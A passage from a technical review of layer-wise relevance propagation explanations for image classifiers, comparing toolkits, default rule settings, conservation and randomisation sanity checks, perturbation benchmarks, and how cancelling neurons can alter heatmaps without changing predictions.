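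Most of the packages that Alber reviewed supported only one method or one framework. The LRP Toolbox had versions for Python, MATLAB and Caffe. DeepExplain, for TensorFlow, included only the epsilon version of LRP. iNNvestigate, which Alber helped write, was the broadest and covered several LRP rules as well as PatternNet and PatternAttribution. On 512 images with VGG-16, it ran up to 29 times faster than the LRP Toolbox on the same CPU, and up to 510 times faster when iNNvestigate used a graphics card and the toolbox used the CPU.

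Much of this is now out of date. The most widely used toolkits now run on PyTorch, and attention layers, which Alber listed as an unsolved problem, have the rules described in the previous section. Alber also warned that different decompositions of the same network can give different explanations, for example when software treats a convolution and its batch normalisation as two layers or as one. Nobody knew then how much this mattered, but Pahde and colleagues have since measured the effect of canonisation on several image classifiers and found that it was sometimes large.

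### Six current toolkits

Captum is a general explanation library for PyTorch that includes LRP among its many methods. Zennit specialises in LRP and similar methods. The R package innsight, by Koenen and Wright, accepts models from several R libraries. RelevancePropagation.jl is the Julia-XAI toolkit. LXT comes from the AttnLRP researchers. Its *Drop-in replacements* lists functions that compute the same output as PyTorch's own but return relevance in the backward pass.

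| Toolkit | Framework | LRP rules | How users assign rules | Folding of batch normalisation | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNNvestigate | Keras | Epsilon, alpha-beta, z-plus, box and others | By conditions on layers | Possible by editing the network graph | Image classifiers up to DenseNet and NASNet |
| Zennit | PyTorch | Epsilon, gamma, alpha-beta, z-plus, w-squared, flat, box | Presets, or by layer type or name | Yes, with special versions for VGG and ResNet | Any PyTorch network, if every layer gets a suitable rule |
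| Captum | PyTorch | Epsilon by default, also α = 1 with β = 0 | One layer at a time | No | Two-dimensional convolutions, linear layers, pooling, ReLU, tanh |
| innsight | R | LRP-0, epsilon, alpha-beta | By layer type | No | Dense and convolutional networks |
| RelevancePropagation.jl | Julia (Flux) | As in Zennit, plus one for layer normalisation | Presets, or by layer type or position | Yes | Chains, parallel branches and skip connections |
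| LXT | PyTorch | AttnLRP rules | By replacing functions | – | Transformers |

Koenen and Wright tested iNNvestigate 2.0.2, Zennit 0.5.0 and Captum 0.6.0. Zennit has since reached version 1.0.0, and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* lists Captum 0.8.0.

The toolkits iNNvestigate and innsight build a copy of the network with the rules inside its layers, so innsight has to support every layer type, even one that only rearranges values. Captum and Zennit keep the original network and temporarily override the gradient of individual layers, which is more flexible and usually faster. In Koenen and Wright's tests on dense networks with many layers, innsight took 10 to 15 times as long as Captum and Zennit. But when the gradient is overridden, the backward pass still runs through an operation that has no rule.

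*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* presents Zennit together with CoRelAy, which analyses the maps of a whole dataset, and ViRelAy, which displays the results. According to Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021), researchers had already used the three tools on millions of ImageNet images to find cases where a classifier relied on artefacts. In a simpler analysis, Alber computed LRP maps for the whole ImageNet validation set and found that "basketball" was the class with the least relevance inside the labelled boxes. VGG-16 apparently recognised the sports scene, and it classified a basketball without such a scene as a ping-pong ball.

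### Missing optimised methods

Of the six toolkits, only iNNvestigate supports fitted patterns. Version 2.0.2 ran on Keras 2.10 in Koenen and Wright's tests, so someone with a newer PyTorch model would have to reimplement PatternAttribution. Most of that work would be fitting the patterns, since the backward pass is easy to write.

None of the toolkits includes a parameter search such as EVO-LRP, but one is easy to add, because a search can call an existing toolkit in a loop and change α, γ or ε each time. The trainable modules of Yang and colleagues are harder to add, because fitting them requires differentiating the backward pass.

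The toolkits also lack Sinkhorn relevance propagation, which doesn't fit their usual design because each rule uses one layer's input, output and incoming relevance, while the Sinkhorn method repeatedly adjusts factors across the whole network. The repaired alpha-beta rule of Gibaru and Nyiri works one neuron at a time, so a user could add it as a custom rule.

### How closely the toolkits agree

Koenen and Wright compared innsight with the Python toolkits on 1,600 small networks (32 architectures with 50 random initialisations each). They gave every network 16 random inputs and counted a mean difference of up to 0.000001 as rounding error. Captum's and Zennit's results differed from innsight's by far less than this on the LRP rules they share with it. iNNvestigate's results agreed with innsight's on LRP-0 and epsilon, except in a few networks with saturated tanh units, but differed clearly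 on alpha-beta whenever a network had biases.

This is good evidence that the basic formulas are right. But the networks were untrained, had only two layers with weights, and contained no batch normalisation or residual connections, where most problems occur. Koenen and Wright also used the same rule parameters in every toolkit, so they didn't test what happens when users accept the defaults.

### Default settings

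By default, Captum applies the epsilon rule in every layer, and innsight applies LRP-0. If ε is tiny, both amount to gradient times input on a ReLU network, which produces noisy heatmaps when the network is deep. To get the smooth heatmaps of published composites, users have to assign the rules themselves.

The default ε is 0.000001 in Zennit and RelevancePropagation.jl but 0.01 in innsight. For the neuron with contributions of 10 and −9.99 and a relevance of 1, the smaller value gives shares of about 1000 and −999, and the larger one gives 500 and −499.5. A user can check whether this matters for a given network by dividing ε by 10 and comparing the two maps.

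The defaults for alpha-beta differ even more. Zennit and RelevancePropagation.jl use α = 2 and β = 1 with a minus sign between the two terms. innsight uses the plus sign of the 2015 paper and α = 0.5, so β is also 0.5. With these defaults, the third input of the example neuron gets −4 in the first two toolkits and 2 in innsight. Setting α = 2 in innsight makes β = −1 and gives −4 there too. The documentation can add to the confusion: Zennit lists an error for values of α and β that do not sum to one, although its own defaults sum to 3. (Their difference has to be 1.)

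Running this neuron through a toolkit shows which convention the toolkit uses. In Captum, the layer has to be inside a container such as `Sequential`, because Captum looks for layers only among a model's components. A bare linear layer has no components, so it gets no rule. The result is then the gradient times the output, (4, 8, −8), instead of (4, 2, −2).

Z-plus results can also differ between toolkits when activations are negative. A GitHub user pointed out that Captum's rule for α = 1 and β = 0 removes negative weights, whereas the published rule removes negative contributions. With activations of 3 and −1 and weights of 1 and 2, the contributions are 3 and −2. The published rule gives all the relevance to the first input. Captum's rule removes nothing because both weights are positive, so a neuron with a relevance of 1 passes on 3 and −2. In a ReLU network, this mainly affects the first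 layer, because normalised pixels can be negative.

### Biases

Koenen and Wright traced the disagreement with iNNvestigate to the bias, using a neuron with one input of 1, a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25. Its output is 0.75. Under z-plus, innsight assigns the input a relevance of 0.75 and iNNvestigate assigns it 1, probably because iNNvestigate adds the whole bias to the positive sum even though it is negative.

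One of Alber's printed versions of z-plus does exactly this. Another, a few lines later, drops the bias altogether, even though both are meant to implement the same rule. Zennit has an option to drop it too. Trying the neuron with a negative and a positive bias distinguishes the three treatments:

| What z-plus adds to the denominator | Relevance of the input, bias −0.25 | Relevance of the input, bias 0.25 |
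|---|---|---|
| Positive part of the bias | 0.75 | 1 |
| Whole bias | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Adding the whole bias can inflate relevance considerably. With a bias of −0.9, for example, the neuron outputs only 0.1, but the input would receive a relevance of 1.

### Operations without a rule

Zennit and iNNvestigate use the ordinary gradient wherever no rule applies. This is correct for operations such as cropping or padding, but for other operations it can multiply the relevance by an arbitrary factor.

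Captum is stricter and raises an error for any layer type not on its list. A GitHub user working with a video classifier got around this by adding three-dimensional convolutions to the list. LRP then ran, though the user wasn't sure the result meant anything. The edit was reasonable because a three-dimensional convolution is linear, like a two-dimensional one. For a softmax, the same edit would remove the error without providing a suitable rule.

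Captum's check also covers only layers that exist as separate objects. If the code adds two branches with a plus sign, Captum raises no error and assigns the full relevance to each branch, as Zennit does without its ResNet canoniser.

A good test for any ReLU network is to set every rule to LRP-0 and compare the map with gradient times input. The two should agree up to rounding, even with biases, if max-pooling passes all its relevance to the largest input. A missing rule or an unhandled addition will usually break the agreement. This test doesn't cover the special parts of rules such as z-plus, which have to be tested with the small examples above.

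A second test checks whether relevance is conserved. Captum can return the difference between the output and the total relevance of the inputs. Captum's *LRP* attributes a nonzero difference to ε, but biases also cause one. A user can separate a bug from ordinary bias relevance by running the test on a copy of the network with all biases set to zero, using a tiny ε and a rule that conserves relevance.

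### Unfolded batch normalisation

The earlier example of batch normalisation had a linear layer with inputs (1, 1), weights (1, −1.5) and a total of −0.5, which the normalisation turned into an output of 3. If the user does not fold the two layers, the toolkits send different amounts of relevance down to the linear layer:

| Toolkit | Treatment of batch normalisation | Relevance passed down |
|---|---|---|
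| Captum | Epsilon rule | −1 |
| RelevancePropagation.jl, preset composites | Relevance passes unchanged | 3 |
| Zennit, no rule assigned | Ordinary gradient | 6 |

Both Zennit and RelevancePropagation.jl have a preset called EpsilonGammaBox, so even a report that names the preset may not determine the map.

Captum's treatment is harmless if the linear layer also uses the epsilon rule with a tiny ε, since the inputs then get relevances of 2 and −3, as in the folded network. But if the user switches only the linear layer to z-plus, the first input gets −1 instead of the 1 that folding would give, so the map shows supporting evidence as counter-evidence.

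One can check the folding by comparing the network's logits before and after it in evaluation mode. They should match up to rounding. If the maps still differ noticeably, the explanation should use the folded network. Zennit undoes the folding when the explanation is finished, but a model saved before then will contain the altered weights.

### Starting values, rule order and colours

Some differences arise before or after the backward pass. Several of Zennit's code examples start with a relevance of 1 at every output. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, this explains all the classes at once. To explain one class, the user has to set the relevance to 1 at that class's output and 0 at the others.

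Captum's source code already multiplies relevances by the output score. According to its documentation, however, the relevances sum to 1 and users have to multiply them by the score to compare them with other toolkits' results. A user who follows the documentation therefore multiplies twice, so a logit of 11 gets a map that sums to 121 if no relevance is lost during propagation. Adding up the relevances for one image reveals the mistake.

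A composite copied from one toolkit to another can also assign different rules, even with its entries in the same order. If two entries apply to the same layer, Zennit uses the first, while in Julia-XAI's example the later entry replaces the earlier one. It is therefore worth printing the rule each layer received.

Finally, the plotting code combines three colour channels into one value per pixel. One of Alber's plotting functions adds the channels' relevances, and another adds their absolute values. A pixel with relevances of 3, −3 and 0 in its channels is neutral with the first function and may be among the brightest with the second. Both functions also scale each picture by its own largest value, so multiplying every relevance in a map by ten doesn't change the picture.

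## Testing whether the explanation can be trusted

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. Looking at the heatmaps isn't enough to decide which explanation to believe. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a trained network nor training data. Better checks require anything from one extra sum to a purpose-built dataset.

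### Adding up the relevance

The check described earlier takes the least compute. It compares the total relevance of the inputs, biases and stabilisers with the starting score, and needs one backward pass.

Passing the conservation check shows that the code neither loses nor duplicates relevance, but not that the relevance reached the right pixels. Failing it doesn't prove that a map is bad, either, since PatternAttribution doesn't conserve relevance and its maps still did well when Kindermans and colleagues removed image patches.

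### Explaining a second class

Two backward passes are enough to check whether a relevance map depends on the class being explained. Sixt and colleagues applied the z-plus rule to VGG-16 to explain both "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for one photograph. After they rescaled each map to the range 0 to 1, the two were nearly identical, with an L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) of only 0.0004.

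The cause is repeated multiplication by matrices without negative entries. For a given image, the z-plus fractions depend on the weights and activations but not on the class. Take two layers of two neurons each, with these fractions:

$$Z_{\text{upper}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z_{\text{lower}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column shows how one neuron divides its relevance, so its entries add up to 1. Suppose all of class A's relevance starts on one top neuron and all of class B's starts on the other.

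| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| After the upper layer | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| After the lower layer | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.49, 0.51) |

The starting points have nothing in common, but the maps are close after two layers. Each step replaces a neuron's relevance with a weighted average of the columns below, and these averages are closer together than the columns themselves. Here the gap shrinks to 30% of its size in each layer, so ten layers would leave a gap of about 0.000006.

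Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix whose columns all point in the same direction, with exceptions such as columns that don't overlap. Once the columns align, the class being explained can change only the map's brightness, which most plots rescale. Convergence across the image is slower in convolutional layers because each neuron connects to only a small area.

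Negative shares can prevent this. If both layers had the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

the maps would end at (2.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 2.5). The classes stay apart, but the gap doubles in every layer, and any noise in the starting relevance can grow with it.

When Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from random vectors, z-plus gave a median cosine similarity between the results above 0.999999, even in a six-layer network. Alpha-beta with α = 2 also converged. With α = 5 it converged less on VGG-16, but the maps were noisy. DeepLIFT did not converge, because its positive and negative scores interact during the backward pass. It did converge when the researchers removed that interaction.

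A composite with LRP-0 in the dense layers helps less on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16. ResNet-50 has only one dense layer, and the average pooling below it gives every position the same relevance vector. The last convolutions work on a 7 by 7 grid, where a few layers are enough to mix most positions. A composite that passed testing on VGG-16 therefore needs to be tested again on another network.

Similar maps for different classes aren't always wrong, since two species of bird share most of their features. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) go further in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, arguing that similar maps are unsurprising because an image classifier detects all the important features before its last layer, and that separating classes may be an overstated goal for networks trained on one object per image. This fairly describes the lower layers, but the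 last layer determines whether the answer is "cat" or "dog", and a map that ignores it can't explain that choice.

### Contrastive LRP

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found the same problem in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. When they used z-plus above the first layer, the maps for the top three classes were almost identical, and a single map for ten randomly chosen classes together looked nearly the same too. They attribute this to the pattern of active neurons and max-pooling choices, which is the same for every class. That can't be the whole reason, because LRP-0 uses the same pattern and its maps do change with the class.

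Their remedy is to subtract a map for everything else:

$$R_{\text{contrastive}} = \max(0,\; R_{\text{class}} - R_{\text{other}}).$$

One version spreads the class's score evenly over all the other classes and propagates it from there. Another negates the class's weights in the last layer, as contrastive excitation backpropagation does. The two maps being subtracted have the same total relevance, so they don't need rescaling first.

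In the example with two matrices, subtracting class B's map from class A's gives (0.09, −0.09), and setting the negative value to zero leaves (0.09, 0). The reverse subtraction gives (0, 0.09). The two maps look completely different, although they come from only 9% of the relevance. After ten layers they would come from only 0.0006%, but their plots would look exactly the same as before. Sixt and colleagues make essentially this objection, saying that the subtraction leaves the convergence unresolved. The subtraction also makes the two-class check nearly worthless for contrastive maps, because it almost guarantees that they differ.

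Gu and colleagues therefore needed another measurement. They covered a 9-by-9-pixel patch around the most relevant point in each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and recorded how much the activation of the correct class fell.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, even spread | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive, negated weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Z-plus with the box rule | 0.162 | 0.371 |
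| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |

The subtraction helped clearly on AlexNet and only slightly on VGG-16, where guided backpropagation did best.

An even spread also puts most of the penalty on classes that barely compete with the target. Suppose the target is "zebra", and a network gives it a probability of 0.6, "elephant" 0.39 and the other 998 classes 0.01 in total. Elephant receives only 1/999 of the penalty, although it is the only serious competitor. In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) instead start the backward pass from the gradient of the softmax. The target class gets $p_t(1 - p_t)$ and every other class $n$ gets $-p_t p_n$. Zebra then starts with 0.24 and elephant with −0.234, which is 97.5% of the total penalty.

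They tested this on VGG-16 by masking a small patch around the most relevant point. For the correct class, their method lowered the probability more than the other LRP variants did. When they explained the class with the second-highest probability, which often belongs to a different object, their method did best at every patch size. Masking the point chosen by ordinary LRP raised the probability of the class being explained, which suggests that the point lay on the other object. This is strong evidence that class-insensitive maps mislead, and the test is easy to repeat. Their method worked poorly when the object filled the whole image or was an insignificant part of it.

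### Randomising the network

A map that reflects what a network learned should change if that learning is removed. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, from the top layer down, and compared each new map with the original. This needs no further training. In a second test, which takes more compute, they trained another network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

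The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, while those from guided backpropagation barely did. Sixt and colleagues later found that a bug in the implementation had kept some of the guided maps identical for early layers, but guided backpropagation also failed their own tests. They extended the test to LRP and found that z-plus maps on VGG-16 stayed similar even after they randomised some of the convolutions. Sometimes only the sign of the map flipped, so they also compared each map with its inverse.

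In gradient times input maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when computed on absolute values. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, which randomisation doesn't change. LRP-0 equals gradient times input in ReLU networks, so tests of it should keep the signs.

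In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the model's weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomised. In their experiments on three image classifiers, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did poorly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient methods when the researchers covered parts of the image.

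One problem is that noise passes. SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero. With variances of 0.05 and a $C$ of 0.0009, the factor is 0.009, so the maps count as almost completely different, which is the best possible result. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would win.

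Another problem is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no upper layer can make it relevant. In ResNet-34, randomising one late convolution hardly changed the logits because the skip connection carried most of the signal around it. A faithful map should therefore hardly change either. Large activations also tend to stay important under random weights. If two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as large, then when the large ones raise a neuron's total, the small ones have about a 3% chance of raising it by more.

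Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be pass or fail, with no ranking among the methods that pass. This seems right, but z-plus still has a problem. Their arguments explain why maps should stay partly similar, but not why they should be the same for every class.

The result of the randomisation test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed the test on these images. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that maps from modified backward passes represent the input information used in a decision, not scores for the inputs. If so, a z-plus map may still show which parts of the input the network used, but its values shouldn't be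 read as amounts of evidence.

### Removing pixels

The perturbation test is the first of these checks to compare the relevance map with the network's output. It needs dozens or hundreds of forward passes per image.

The main weakness of this test is that a photograph with grey squares is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the network lost useful evidence, or because the edges of the squares disturbed it. Patches in random positions give a rough estimate of the general damage. In the test by Gu and colleagues on VGG-16, a random patch lowered the score by 0.081 and the best-placed one by 0.448, so most of that larger drop came from the choice of position. With many patches the damage accumulates, and the comparison with random patches becomes less reliable.

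Published tests differ in almost every setting:

| Study | Area removed | Replacement | Score recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindermans and colleagues | 9 by 9 pixels, 100 times | Mean colour of the patch | Probability |
| Binder and colleagues | 8 by 8 or 15 by 15 pixels, 30 times | Blurred copy | Probability |
| Gu and colleagues | 9 by 9 pixels, once | Dataset average at that position | Activation |
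| Iwana and colleagues | 1 to 9 pixels wide, once | Dataset average | Probability |

Gu and colleagues found that the plain gradient performed slightly better than LRP on VGG-16, while Binder and colleagues found that several LRP variants performed much better than the gradient on other networks. The two studies used different networks, rules and removal procedures, so it is impossible to tell how much of the reversal is due to what replaced the removed input.

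The replacement alone can reverse a ranking, as it does in the two-layer network. At the input (2, 1), where the network's output is 3, LRP-0 ranks $x_2$ first and z-plus ranks $x_1$ first.

| Replacement values for $x_1$, $x_2$ | Output without $x_1$ | Output without $x_2$ | LRP-0 score | Z-plus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 3 | −0.33 | 0.33 |

The second row would apply if the two inputs averaged 0 and 1, respectively. Replacing $x_2$ with its average would then change nothing, and z-plus does better. Both rows are valid, but the first measures the inputs' contributions relative to zero and the second relative to a typical example. In DeepLIFT, the user makes this choice explicitly by setting a reference input.

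The test is worth running with at least two replacements. If two rules swap ranks when the replacement changes, the test hasn't shown that either is better.

Retraining the network on the altered images avoids unfamiliar inputs, but the new network may use features that the old one ignored. If two pixels carry the same information and the original network relied on only one, the retrained network performs just as well without that one. Sixt and colleagues report that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than random in an earlier retraining benchmark. Arras and colleagues found the same two methods among the best in their own test, and suspect that retraining moves too far from the original network.

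### Images with a known answer

CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark by Arras and colleagues, tests explanations without altering the image or the network. It pairs computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Only the sphere should matter for this question, and the program that generates the scene records which pixels belong to it.

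The dataset contains 10,000 images, with 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 that are more complex. The network combines a small convolutional network for the image with a recurrent network for the question and answers 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

Two measures compare a map with the target's pixels:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\text{relevance on the target}}{\text{total relevance}}, \qquad \text{rank accuracy} = \frac{\text{top } K \text{ pixels on the target}}{K},$$

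where $K$ is the number of pixels in the target. The average target covers 428 of 16,384 pixels, so a uniform map would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03. The table gives the results for simple questions that the network answered correctly.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Z-plus, box rule at the pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Z-plus in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
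| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Squared gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GradCAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The epsilon rule in the last three layers, with z-plus below and the box rule at the pixels, was as good as the best setting or slightly worse. Extending epsilon to all the fully connected layers was consistently worse, and using it throughout the network did very poorly. Folding batch normalisation did not help. So the composite that separates classes on VGG-16 did not improve results here, and the rules from the Taylor derivation did best.

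The maps can also help explain mistakes. When asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown". LRP assigned no relevance to the ball, and Arras and colleagues conclude that the network had based its answer on a small brown cylinder instead. For this reason, they exclude wrong answers from the scores.

The scores somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy. Before measuring mass accuracy, the researchers squared the relevance in each colour channel and added the results, because this gave LRP its best score. If the target's pixels each had a relevance of 3 and an equal number of other pixels had 1, squaring would raise the mass accuracy from 0.75 to 0.9. Squaring also removes the signs, so the benchmark can't test whether negative relevance is in the right place.

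Arras and colleagues acknowledge that they chose each method's settings on the same simple questions for which they report results. With so many questions, chance has little effect on the scores, and LRP still reached 0.82 on the strictest version of the complex questions with the same settings. But users with real photographs have no target masks to help them choose settings. Integrated gradients drops from 0.71 to 0.27 when the reference image is black instead of the average colour, and users would have no way to tell which to use in an ordinary application.

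Using the masks also assumes that the network relies only on pixels inside them, but it could judge an object's shape from its shadow, which lies outside the mask. Questions about colour are safer because the colour is visible only on the object. LRP's mass accuracy on these questions was 0.87.

A high score doesn't show that the map depends on the answer, because the question can influence the map through layers below the final ones, as the exchange over z-plus in the section on Taylor expansions showed. Success on grey backgrounds also doesn't guarantee success on photographs, where a network may legitimately use the surroundings.

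GradCAM passes the randomisation test but comes last here, while guided backpropagation fails that test and does fairly well. GradCAM's poor result partly reflects its coarse maps, which can depend on the right weights and still be too blurred to find a small sphere. Its rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55 when the target is large.

### Changing the map but not the prediction

All these checks assume that nobody is trying to deceive the user. Sarpong and Commey say it is well documented that adversarial manipulation can produce arbitrary maps while barely changing the prediction. Sixt and colleagues mention two examples that alter the model. In one, researchers slightly changed a network's architecture so that they could alter its GradCAM maps at will. In the other, researchers designed a biased classifier so that LIME and SHAP would not reveal its bias.

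Even the two-layer network shows that LRP has similar weak points. We can add two identical hidden neurons, each computing $\text{ReLU}(27x_1)$, and connect one to the output with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1. Their contributions cancel for every input, so the network's function is unchanged. But the z-plus rule counts only the positive contribution. At (2, 1), that contribution is 54, compared with 6 from $h_1$, so most of the relevance goes to $x_1$.

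| Network | LRP-0 | Z-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Extra pair computes $\text{ReLU}(27x_1)$ | (0, 3) | (2.9, 0.1) |
| Extra pair computes $\text{ReLU}(54x_2)$ | (0, 3) | (0.2, 2.8) |

LRP-0 is immune because the two paths also cancel in the backward pass. PatternAttribution is immune for the same reason, since the twin neurons have equal patterns and opposite weights. But its patterns are fitted to data, so whoever supplies that data can still influence the map.

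A perturbation test might not reveal the trick. The z-plus map in the last row ranks $x_2$ first and scores 0.67 when inputs are replaced with zero, compared with −0.67 for the original network. A network's owner could therefore improve its explanation score without changing any of its predictions.

Manipulating the *input* has the opposite effect on the two rules. Earlier examples showed that the LRP-0 map can jump when a hidden neuron switches on, while the z-plus map hardly moves. An attacker who can change pixels slightly would therefore look for these switching points.

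Smoother rules make it harder to attack an explanation through the input, and rules that keep negative contributions make it harder to attack one through neurons that cancel each other. An auditor who receives a network from someone with an interest in the result could compute relevance maps with both kinds of rule. A large disagreement between the maps is a reason to inspect the weights and test individual features directly, though it doesn't prove manipulation, since ordinary networks produce it too.

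### What tuning does to the checks

A rule's result on this check depends on how much negative relevance it passes on. Neither conservation nor dependence on the class separates hand-set rules from optimised ones. LRP-0 and z-plus are both hand-set, but only LRP-0 depends on the class. PatternAttribution, which is learned from data, converges much as z-plus does.

The clearest difference appears on new images and with a new replacement, because only an optimised rule has values fitted to the old ones. Choosing a rule by some criterion also uses up that criterion as evidence:

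| How someone chose the rule | Check that no longer counts |
|---|---|
| By looking at heatmaps | Whether the heatmaps look sensible |
| By making conservation a constraint | Whether relevance adds up |
| By a search on blurred patches | The perturbation test with blurred patches |
| By fitting a mask to each image | Perturbation tests in general, unless someone retrains the network |
| By accuracy on known targets | Accuracy on the same kind of target |
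| By how much maps differ between classes | The two-class check and randomisation, because noise also makes maps differ |

The first row applies to most hand-made composites, so a heatmap from one of them that clearly shows an object is weak evidence that the network relied on that object.

Randomisation tests need extra care with fitted rules. If a test randomises the weights but keeps the old patterns, the resulting map still contains information from the trained network, which may explain part of any similarity to the original map. Refitting the patterns removes this information, but then both the network and the rule have changed. A report of the test should state whether the patterns were refitted.
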